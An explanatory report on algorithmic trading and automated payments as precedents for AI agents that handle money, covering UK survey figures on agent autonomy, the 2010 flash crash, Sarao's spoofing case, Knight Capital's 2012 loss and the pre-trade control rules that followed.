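# Algorithmic trading and automated payments as precedents for AI agents that handle money

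## What it means for a program to move money, and how much already moves that way

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, currencies and other assets by rules that people wrote in advance. In automated payment, software at banks and central banks debits one account and credits another when an instruction arrives, usually without anyone looking at the individual transfer. Both are decades old and rely on autonomous programs, meaning software that acts without a person approving each action, whether or not it uses AI.

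AI agents have only recently begun to handle money. An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model and pursues a goal it has been given by taking a series of actions through tools, such as a web browser, a brokerage account or a payment card. People who wonder what will happen when agents handle money often point to older trading and payment programs, which have a long record of working and a few expensive failures. Whether the comparison holds depends on exactly what people handed over to the program in each case.

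### A trade, from order to settlement

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 200,000 shares of one company. Its portfolio manager sends a broker an order, an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity on conditions such as a minimum price and a deadline. Until the order is sent, a person makes every decision and can choose not to send it.

Selling 200,000 shares at once would push the price down, so the broker hands the order to an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to market by a fixed rule. The rule might be to sell a few hundred shares a minute, more when the market is busy and fewer when it is quiet. Each small order goes through a pre-trade control, an automatic check that can block it before it reaches the market if it is too large, too far from the last price, or beyond the credit the broker allows the client. People set these limits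 beforehand but don't approve the individual orders.

The exchange's software matches each small order with a buyer's order. This is called execution, and it binds both sides to the trade. A trader who is watching can still cancel orders that have not executed, or use a kill switch, which stops the program and cancels all its outstanding orders at once. The exchange also has circuit breakers, which halt trading in one security or the whole market after a large price move. Neither control reverses trades that have already executed. Exchanges annul some plainly mistaken trades, but only under narrow rules, and most of the trades that a faulty program made for the American broker Knight Capital in 2012 stood.

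A clearing house then steps in between buyer and seller, and in the United States the shares and cash change hands on the next business day. At that point the trade reaches settlement finality, meaning nobody can undo the transfer. A firm that discovers an error between execution and settlement cannot withdraw from the trade on its own, so it has a day to find the cash or make offsetting trades. People therefore make nearly all of their judgements before the program starts, and while it runs they can only cancel orders that have not yet executed.

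### A payment, and a second one that works differently

Someone buying a house in Britain may send the money through CHAPS, the Bank of England's system for large same-day payments in sterling. The buyer enters and confirms the account number and the amount. The buyer's bank then verifies the buyer's identity, checks the balance and looks for signs of fraud, mostly using software, and may hold the payment while an employee calls the buyer. These checks are the last routine chance for a person to step in. The bank then sends the instruction to the Bank of England, whose system moves the full sum from one bank's account to the other's, and the payment is final. To get the money back, a buyer who typed the wrong account number needs the recipient's cooperation or a compensation scheme.

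A customer who pays an electricity bill by direct debit signs a mandate once and does not approve each payment. A mandate is the recorded set of limits within which a person or firm lets a program act for them. This one lets the electricity company's program work out what the customer owes each month and collect it. In exchange, the customer can object afterwards. British banks refund wrongly collected direct debits, and American consumers have weeks to dispute a debit they did not authorise. Much of the protection therefore comes after the money moves, whereas with CHAPS it comes before. Both arrangements suit their purpose, but they put very different demands on whoever is supposed to catch a mistake.

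The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI* reports a March 2026 survey of 150 innovation leaders at British banks. Between 37% and 42% of the banks still relied heavily on manual work and exception handling, even for routine tasks such as standing orders, direct debits and the daily posting of interest. Only 10% to 13% fully automated them. SaaScada sells core banking software and has an interest in the result, so the figures may overstate the problem. Still, many "automated" payments evidently depend on staff to handle the cases a program can't.

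### Instruction, strategy, goal

These examples differ in how much the person leaves to the program. A standing order to pay the rent on the first of the month fixes the payee, the amount and the date, so the program has nothing to work out. The same is true of an order to sell a share if its price reaches a certain level. Such a program may carry out an instruction that no longer makes sense, but unless it malfunctions, its owner can know in advance exactly what it will do.

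The pension fund's execution algorithm follows a fixed strategy. A person chose the rule that turns market data into orders, and the rule does not change while the program runs, though nobody knows beforehand which orders it will send at 11.04 because that depends on the market. Most trading programs follow fixed strategies, including the selling program at the centre of the 2010 flash crash. Their failures tend to come from conditions their designers did not anticipate.

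An AI agent can work towards an open-ended goal, meaning one where the program chooses the steps. If the goal is "Cut the fund's exposure to this company by Friday without losing more than 2%", the agent might sell shares, buy options or ask a broker for a quote on the whole block. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes a loop in which the system breaks the objective into sub-tasks, selects and calls tools, observes intermediate results and revises its approach.

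The mandate matters much more for a program with an open-ended goal than for a standing order, where the mandate and the program are practically the same thing. With an open-ended goal, only the mandate separates the steps the owner would accept from those the owner would not. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, had addressed this problem by November 2026. In guidance summarised in The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA asks firms whose customers use AI agents to work out how they will establish that they are dealing with an agent, what consents are in place and what the agent may do. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all.

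Delegating to a program is not a new idea. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, who was then leaving the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, spoke in November 2026 of a "new age of delegation" but stressed that delegating to an agent whose aims may diverge from one's own is an old problem. Fund managers, for example, have long worked under written mandates. The three degrees also do not rank programs by danger. Knight Capital's program had no goals, yet it lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour because it traded fast and in large amounts, and its trades were hard to reverse.

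### What to ask of each case

Three questions make the cases comparable: what did someone delegate, who could stop the program, and who bore the loss?

Firms often delegate less to a program than it first seems. A bank that "lets AI trade" may only be letting a model choose when to make sales that a person has already ordered.

Oversight of a program that moves money is the ability to see what the program does and to correct or stop it in time. The formal power to intervene matters less than whether anyone could have used it. A trader with a kill switch but no alarm has very little oversight, as does a bank that notices a bad transfer after settlement is final.

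The party that loses money because of a program may not be the one responsible for it. The loss may fall on the program's owner, a customer, a lender, or strangers who traded at a false price. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or firm to explain, repair and pay for what a program did, and opinions differ on who should have this duty. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who should be accountable for AI in finance, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, compared with 18% of financial firms. The firms' most common answer, at 35%, was to decide case by case.

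### How much trading and payment already runs on programs

The commonly cited figure for the proportion of US stock trading done by algorithms, usually a large majority, rests on thin evidence. Around 2009, consultancies and newspapers published estimates that high-frequency firms, which trade at great speed on their own account, made up more than half of US share volume. In January 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, repeated such estimates in a consultation paper and warned that they varied widely. People have repeated the numbers without the warning ever since, often with "algorithmic" in place of "high-frequency".

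That substitution matters because it leaves out traders like the pension fund in the example above, which is not a high-frequency firm but uses an algorithm to sell its shares. Counting only the fast proprietary firms makes the share of algorithmic trading too low, while counting every order that a program touched brings it close to the whole market, which tells the reader little. The figure also depends on how the two sides of each trade are counted. If programs did half of all buying and half of all selling, and buyers and sellers were matched at random, a program would be on at least one side of 75% of trades, so the same market could be described as 50% or 75% algorithmic.

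The data on futures are better, because orders on the main American exchanges are marked to show whether a person or a program entered them. In 2015, economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, used those marks to show that programs took part in most of the trading in currency and interest-rate contracts, but in much less of the trading in farm products. For currencies, a group of central banks working through the Bank for International Settlements estimated in 2020 that execution algorithms handled a minority of spot trading, the exchange of currencies for near-immediate delivery. These figures are old for a fast-changing business. They also shouldn't be compared as the algorithmic share of each market, because the equities figure measures the presence of a type of firm, the futures figure measures how orders were entered, and the currency figure measures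 the use of one type of program.

Figures for payment volumes are much more reliable, because the operator of each system counts every transfer. In the mid-2020s Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large dollar transfers, carried several trillion dollars on an ordinary business day in somewhat under a million transfers. T2, its counterpart for the euro, handled about two trillion euros a day, and CHAPS, the counterpart for sterling, handled hundreds of billions of pounds in roughly two hundred thousand payments. The automated clearing house, the American network for direct debits and credits such as bills and wages, carried far more payments, over a hundred million a day, but most of them were small.

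These sums show how much money programs carry, but they don't measure how much of it programs decided to send. For example, a company treasurer has often chosen the payee and amount of a Fedwire transfer. Estimates of the share of trading done by algorithms are flawed, but they try to measure something closer to decisions.

### How far AI agents have got

The best evidence on AI agents in finance comes from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents and a further 14% planned to within a year.

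What the agents may do is another matter. All of the following are shares of the 105:

| What firms let agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so many firms evidently run several kinds of agents. Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two firms. At most 9% of the firms expected to give agents sensitive jobs such as placing trades, sending payments or deciding a customer's case, including deployments planned for the coming year. Firms mostly use agents for office productivity and writing code.

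In the terms used above, most of these agents have no delegated power over money, and those that act largely follow something like a fixed strategy. The large trading houses appear to set the same limit. The Financial Times reported on 13 November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). These firms are generally willing to trade by computer.

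The survey relies on firms' descriptions of themselves, and Legal 500 points out that the results cover the participants, not the whole sector. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported. The share of firms using any AI rose to 86%, from 75% in the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), but the comparison is shaky because both the respondents and the questions changed.

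Six months earlier, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance had reported that 52% of financial firms were using agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% further along. Pilots cannot explain why this figure is lower than Britain's 80%, because excluding them would widen the gap.

Cambridge's own breakdowns suggest that the mix of firms surveyed accounts for only part of the difference. It surveyed 352 firms worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 203 were fintechs (young, technology-led financial companies), 58% were in emerging or developing economies, and 37% had no more than about 50 staff. Larger firms reported more use than small ones, 57% against 47%, but firms in rich countries reported slightly less than the rest, and fintechs reported more than traditional institutions. The highest rate among the dozen groups the Centre compares was only 69%, for firms already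 advanced in their use of AI.

The remaining explanations are timing and wording. Adoption was growing quickly, and the Cambridge answers were most of a year old when the British results came out. The Centre also defines agentic AI as a system that pursues a goal through its own sequence of steps, whereas the British count includes agents that only recommend. A firm with a capable coding assistant might well answer yes to the British question and hesitate over the Cambridge one. Wording is probably the larger factor, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

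Survey estimates of agentic AI use in Hong Kong's financial industry varied widely in 2026. The securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August and found 30% using agentic AI and 25% piloting it, including for some trading-related activities, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. The research arm of the Hong Kong Academy of Finance, which gathered its answers between January and July, found 13% using it and 56% planning to, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*.

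The figures furthest from Britain's 2% come from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body. CIO Dive reports that in June 2026 it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. Much of the gap may come from how autonomy is defined. If it means any power to act, the British figures imply that between 58% and 88% of firms with agents grant it, depending on how far the categories in the table overlap. If it means acting with little supervision, almost none do. A percentage for "autonomous AI in finance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

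The British answers on supervision are less reassuring about who could stop an agent than the 2% is. Lewis Silkin's summary describes stronger controls before deployment than after it, and DIGIT reports that only around half of the firms carried out ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. Firms were also more likely to report deep technical understanding of AI they had built themselves (77%) than of AI from outside suppliers (24%). A separate survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, reported in IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), found that 42% of banks lacked defined kill switches for AI models that cross preset boundaries. Two software companies, SAS and Microsoft, took part in that research. They use "kill switch" to mean a control that deactivates the model, which is separate from cancelling orders the model has already sent.

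## The flash crash of 2010: a selling program that watched only volume

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by roughly 5% in about five minutes and regained most of the loss within the next twenty, with no news to explain either move. An execution algorithm was selling throughout. It followed a fixed strategy, like the pension fund's program described earlier, and it never malfunctioned. The official account, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), places the algorithm near the start of the chain of events.

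### What the fund handed over

A mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, wanted protection against a falling market. It decided to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. An E-mini is worth $50 for every point of the index, so each contract was then worth about $55,000 and the whole order about $4.1 billion. The fund could keep its shares, and if share prices fell, the gain on the futures would offset part of the loss.

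The fund's algorithm was set to keep selling at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", so it had no price at which to stop and no set period over which to spread the orders. For an earlier sale of the same size, the fund had combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the sale took about twenty minutes.

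The exchange's pre-trade controls did not catch the selling program either. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade, said afterwards that its credit controls and order-size limits had worked as designed. That is probably right, since the program sent many small orders and the controls checked each one separately.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

The market was already weak, mainly because of worries about Greek government debt. Slides that the SEC (2010) presented later that month, using initial data, show how far prices had fallen from the previous day's close:

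| Eastern time | S&P 500 index | E-mini futures |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | −1.78% | −1.78% |
| 2:40 | −4.35% | −4.43% |
| 2:45–2:47 | −8.58% | −9.18% |
| 3:00 | −4.90% | −5.12% |
| 4:00 | −3.30% | −3.48% |

The program started at 2:32 p.m. High-frequency traders bought many of its first contracts, as did investors who wanted to hold them. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, also bought E-minis and at the same time sold either the underlying shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that follows the same index. Their trades spread the selling from the Chicago futures market to the stock market.

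From 2:41 the price of the E-mini dropped about 3% in four minutes. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, yet their combined holdings rose by only about 200. By 2:45:28 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

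Many individual shares went on falling. Some trading firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved so sharply, which left few buyers. Small investors' stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level, then triggered sales at whatever price was available. For a few companies, the best remaining offer to buy was one cent, a placeholder that a dealer had posted without expecting anyone to use it. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. By 3:08 the E-mini was close to its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered too.

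### Why volume looked like demand

Tying sales to volume is normally a cautious rule. Heavy trading usually means many people want to buy, so a seller who supplies a small, steady part of it shouldn't move the price much. If 20,000 contracts were traded in the last minute, the fund's program sells 1,800 in the next, and if 60,000 were traded, it sells 5,400.

But volume counts a contract each time it is traded. Suppose a high-frequency firm buys 1,800 contracts from the fund and within seconds sells them to a second firm, which sells them to a third. That adds 5,400 to the volume, though the only result is that the third firm holds 1,800 contracts it wants to sell. Even if trades among fast traders account for the whole increase from 20,000 to 60,000, the program triples its sales, just as it would if long-term investors had arrived to buy.

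The program's own sales can also raise the volume it responds to, which makes it sell faster. Suppose everyone else trades a steady 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands five times within that minute. The program's first 1,800 contracts then add 9,000 to the volume, so it sells 9% of 29,000, or 2,610, in the next minute. Its sales level off at about 3,270 a minute, some 80% above where they began. If each contract changes hands more than about eleven times, sales keep rising until the order is complete. The figure of five is only for illustration, but 27,000 contracts traded for a net change of 200 suggests that contracts were passed around a great deal.

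### What five seconds changed

The exchange calls its pause Stop Logic. *The Flash Crash*, a *Journal of Finance* study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how it works. The software suspends trading if a cascade of stop orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. During the pause, traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, but none execute. The market reopens with the same kind of auction that starts each day.

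The five-second pause was long for a trading program, though hardly enough time for a person to decide anything. During the pause, buyers could place orders without the risk of an immediate trade in a falling market, and the auction then matched them with sellers at a single price. According to the CFTC and SEC, selling pressure eased and buying interest increased. The fund's program kept running and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts at more than twice its earlier pace as prices rose. The market could apparently absorb this selling once enough buyers had returned.

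Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a draft paper with the same main title as the *Journal of Finance* study, doubt that the pause fully explains the recovery. They found that reports of SPY trades reached the public data feed with growing delays as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label the reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have held back because they could not trust the prices on their screens. The labelling began shortly after the pause, so timing alone can't separate the two explanations. The authors call their evidence preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery.

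### The argument over the cause

CME Group objected to the official account the day after it appeared. It said that the fund's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, that more than half were sold while the market was rising, and that the fund made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. The exchange had an interest in defending its market and a customer, but its figures broadly agree with those of the regulators, who also found that the fund sold 35,000 contracts before the pause and 40,000 after it.

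The 5% figure is weaker evidence in the program's defense than it seems. The program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so when volume doubled from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume was only 4.5% of the new. More importantly, the program's share of total sales is a poor measure of its effect because so many of those sales were the same contracts being resold. Kirilenko and colleagues used account-level records of every E-mini trade to separate investors who were building up or cutting a position from traders who bought and sold all day. During the fall, the selling investors sold 33,944 more contracts than the buying investors bought. The fund's 35,000 contracts were about equal to that gap.

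High-frequency traders held only a small share of those contracts in the meantime. The study put the 16 most active intermediary accounts in this group and found that together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower market makers held at most 1,500. Arbitrageurs and similar traders bought most of the rest, but only after the price had dropped.

The best-known finding of the study is that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. That pattern included selling just ahead of price drops. On the three previous days, high-frequency traders made 55% of the aggressive sales (those that hit an existing buy order) in the last 100 contracts before a price fell, against 34% of such sales overall, and their behaviour on 6 May was similar. Shortly before the pause they also sold about 2,000 contracts while the price dropped further. Selling that does little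 harm in a market with many buyers can do much more when few remain, so the finding does not clear high-frequency traders of blame.

Regulators drew on an early version of the study, and several of its authors had worked for the CFTC, so it does not independently confirm the official account. Aldrich and colleagues provide a more useful check. They examined the full record of orders, including those that never executed, and found the official explanation consistent with the data. They also built a simulation in which a large sale under similar conditions can produce a crash without any news. They stress that such work is limited because nobody can rerun the day and outsiders have never seen the code of the other programs involved.

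The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program could not have pushed the price down because it only posted offers and waited for buyers. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the fund's own trading data and, as Kirilenko and colleagues report, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen explain the crash by a breakdown in the links between markets. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices on different trading venues drifted apart before the crash, and that the securities whose prices separated first were the first to crash. Once arbitrageurs stopped trading between Chicago and the stock market, the fund could sell only to buyers in Chicago. At one point the E-mini was more than 1%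 cheaper than SPY, although both follow the same index. They call their evidence suggestive. Their account fits fairly well with the official one, because it helps explain why a sale that connected markets might have absorbed did so much damage.

### Navinder Sarao

Five years later the American government named another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport. He used a program for spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them as the price moved, so that other traders would see heavy selling and lower their own prices.

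Sarao faced 22 criminal counts when police arrested him in April 2015. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that he pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He also agreed to forfeit $12.9 million, according to Markets Media's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Fraud, Spoofing*. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he received a year's home detention, on top of four months he had already spent in a London jail. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them find other cheats.

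Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he spoofed, but not how much his orders moved the price on 6 May. Aldrich and colleagues tested this and found that sell orders as far from the current price as his had little or no relationship with later price movements. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, though they leave open the possibility that other programs were scanning for such distant orders and withdrew when they found them. On the published evidence, Sarao looks like a minor contributor at most.

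### Every program followed its instructions

The fund's algorithm sold 9% of the previous minute's volume. High-frequency programs kept their holdings small, stop-loss orders sold when prices reached their triggers, and the exchanges' software matched an order to sell Accenture shares with the best available bid, which was one cent. Apart from delays in the data feeds, the crash did not depend on any technical fault. Each owner had chosen a rule that made sense on its own, but nobody had tested how the rules would interact.

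The fund or its broker could have cancelled the remaining orders at any time during the twenty minutes, but the program ran until it had sold everything. The only intervention that clearly helped was automatic.

Yueshen and Menkveld estimate that the fund lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the order's value, by selling too cheaply. Small investors also lost money when their stop-loss orders executed at very low prices, unless an exchange cancelled the trade.

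Neither regulator brought a public enforcement case over the selling algorithm. Using it broke no rule, since none required an execution algorithm to have a price limit, and CME Group described the orders as "legitimate and consistent with market practices". The law on spoofing applied to Sarao because he placed orders he did not intend to trade on, whereas the fund intended to fill all of its orders. Carelessness about the effect of the fund's orders on everyone else was much harder to punish. Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, that "there was no one culprit".

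### The safeguards that followed

The exchanges first cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, all made at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. They chose that threshold after the event, and someone who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price had no remedy. Regulators later approved fixed thresholds, so that traders know in advance which trades are likely to stand.

In June 2010 the exchanges began to introduce single-stock circuit breakers, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. These breakers reacted only after a bad trade had happened. From April 2013 price bands, known as limit up-limit down, replaced them. The bands block trades that are more than a set percentage above or below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5% for most large companies during most of the day. If the market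 stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

Regulators also tightened the market-wide circuit breakers. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close before 3:25 p.m., and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. On 6 May 2010 the index was down more than 8% before 3 p.m., a drop that would halt trading under the present rules but did not under the old ones. The new breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020. Separate rules require brokers to check the orders they send to market, and Knight Capital's failure in 2012 tested those rules.

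The SEC made the price bands permanent in 2019 and the market-wide breakers permanent in 2022. On 24 August 2015 the bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses, most of them in exchange-traded funds, and arbitrageurs struggled to price funds when they couldn't trade the funds or some of the funds' holdings. In June 2024 a fault in the software that publishes the bands let a few shares of Berkshire Hathaway trade about 99% below their real price, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled those trades. As of 2025, the bands covered only the regular trading day, while several exchanges were preparing to trade shares almost around the clock.

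The audit trail has been the hardest reform to put in place. Kirilenko and his co-authors could study the E-mini closely because it traded on a single exchange, which recorded each account's trades. Shares traded on many venues with separate records, and regulators took almost five months to publish their full account of the crash. In 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that tracks each order in American shares and options from entry to execution or cancellation and links it to a customer. Firms began reporting to it in 2020.

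In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers, after complaints about privacy and the risk of theft. Investigators could still use coded identifiers to link a customer's orders. That July a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how to pay for the audit trail, and the agency said that year that it would review the whole project. At the start of 2026 the audit trail was still collecting orders, but its cost and scope were in dispute.

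## Knight Capital, 2012: a faulty program and the rules on market access

Knight Capital, a broker and trading firm in Jersey City, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012. On the morning of 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because one of its programs spent about 45 minutes making trades that no customer had ordered. Unlike the selling program of May 2010, which carried out its owner's instructions exactly, Knight's program was faulty. A federal rule intended to prevent such accidents had applied to the firm since July 2011.

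### An old function on the eighth server

Most of what outsiders know about that morning comes from the SEC's order settling its case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The program was an order router called SMARS, which ran on eight servers. It took in customers' orders, known as parent orders, from Knight's other systems and sent smaller child orders to exchanges and other trading venues until each parent order was complete.

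SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. The function would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled, but this did no harm while it was switched off.

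In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the work. The same flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

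When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for each customer order it received, however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS. As a result, 212 small customer orders produced over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. The SEC's (2013) press release announcing the case gives 4 million as the number of orders, and many accounts repeat this, but the SEC's order gives it as the number of executions.

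Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. Its loss on these positions was about four times its 2011 profit. The trading also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume. Shares in a small company, Wizzard Software, rose from $3.50 to $14.76.

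### Warnings that nobody read, and a repair that made things worse

Knight could have caught the fault before the market opened. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

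After the open, senior employees saw a large position building in an internal account, the 33 Account, which held executions that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Because the account collected positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell where this one came from. The tool they were using, PMON, displayed positions without their limits and gave no automatic warning. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning.

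Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is a common first response when new software fails, but customers' orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those seven servers as well as the eighth.

Knight could have stopped the losses at any time by disconnecting SMARS from the market. Its staff had no procedure for deciding when to do so, and for much of the 45 minutes they evidently did not know that SMARS was the source. The market's circuit breakers did little to help because they respond to a stock's price, not a firm's losses.

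### The Market Access Rule, clause by clause

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), usually called the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, without checking the orders first. The SEC's release introducing the rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), expressly covers brokers that provide this kind of "sponsored or direct" access.

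Paragraph (a) defines market access as the ability to trade as a member or subscriber of an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches orders). The definition also covers trading by non-brokers on a venue that a broker runs.

Under paragraph (b), a broker or dealer with market access must set up controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. The duty applies whether it trades for itself, trades for a customer, or lets a customer trade under its identifier. It must also keep a written description of the controls. Knight's description at first left out one of its main trading groups and was still incomplete in the month before the accident.

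Paragraph (c) sets limits that apply before an order goes out. The broker's systems must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset total credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is outside appropriate limits or because they seem to duplicate other orders. The paragraph also requires legal checks, such as blocking trades in securities that a customer may not trade and giving the broker's surveillance staff immediate reports of executions.

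Knight failed both financial tests. The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the flow of orders, and Knight's unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. Knight also had no firm-wide limit that would have stopped the orders. It did check for mistaken orders, but mainly in the systems that handled them before SMARS. At that stage there were 212 ordinary customer orders with no errors to catch. Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, a check that would have exposed the fault almost immediately.

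Paragraph (d) requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a broker cannot leave the financial limits to the customer whose orders those limits are supposed to check. As an exception, a broker may assign some of the legal checks by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end customer better. The first broker keeps overall responsibility.

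Under paragraph (e), the broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule and that the review took place. Paragraph (f) allows the SEC to grant exemptions.

Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012 stating that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC found the certificate defective because it did not state that the firm actually complied, though it accepted that the wording was a drafting error. More seriously, in the reviews behind the certificate, Knight had never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. It had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using weekend test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send faulty orders.

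Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first under the market access rule, and it showed that a firm can misjudge its own compliance when a rule calls for "reasonably designed" controls and "appropriate" thresholds. Knight's staff had assessed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule, largely by listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked. The SEC still had good reason to leave the numbers to the firms, because any fixed dollar limit would be too low for some brokers and far too high for others.

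### The European and British version

The equivalent EU rules are in Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms and trading venues, and in a technical standard called RTS 6. They have applied since January 2018, and Britain kept their requirements when it left the EU. The FCA enforces them there together with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and the largest investment firms.

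The American rule applies to any broker with market access, even if a person types in every order. Article 17 applies to firms that trade by algorithm, meaning that a computer determines details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. Their systems must be able to handle the volume of trading, stay within suitable limits and not send erroneous orders. RTS 6 sets out these requirements in detail.

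A firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from the live market before using it or changing it substantially. It must also check that the algorithm works properly with the trading venue's systems. A person designated by senior management must approve the release, and the firm must then introduce the algorithm cautiously, within preset limits such as those on the number and value of its orders.

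Once the algorithm is running, pre-trade controls must limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. The standard also requires a control that switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions until an authorised employee turns it back on. This control addresses the kind of failure seen in Power Peg. The trader in charge and a separate risk function must both monitor trading in real time, and alerts must reach them within five seconds.

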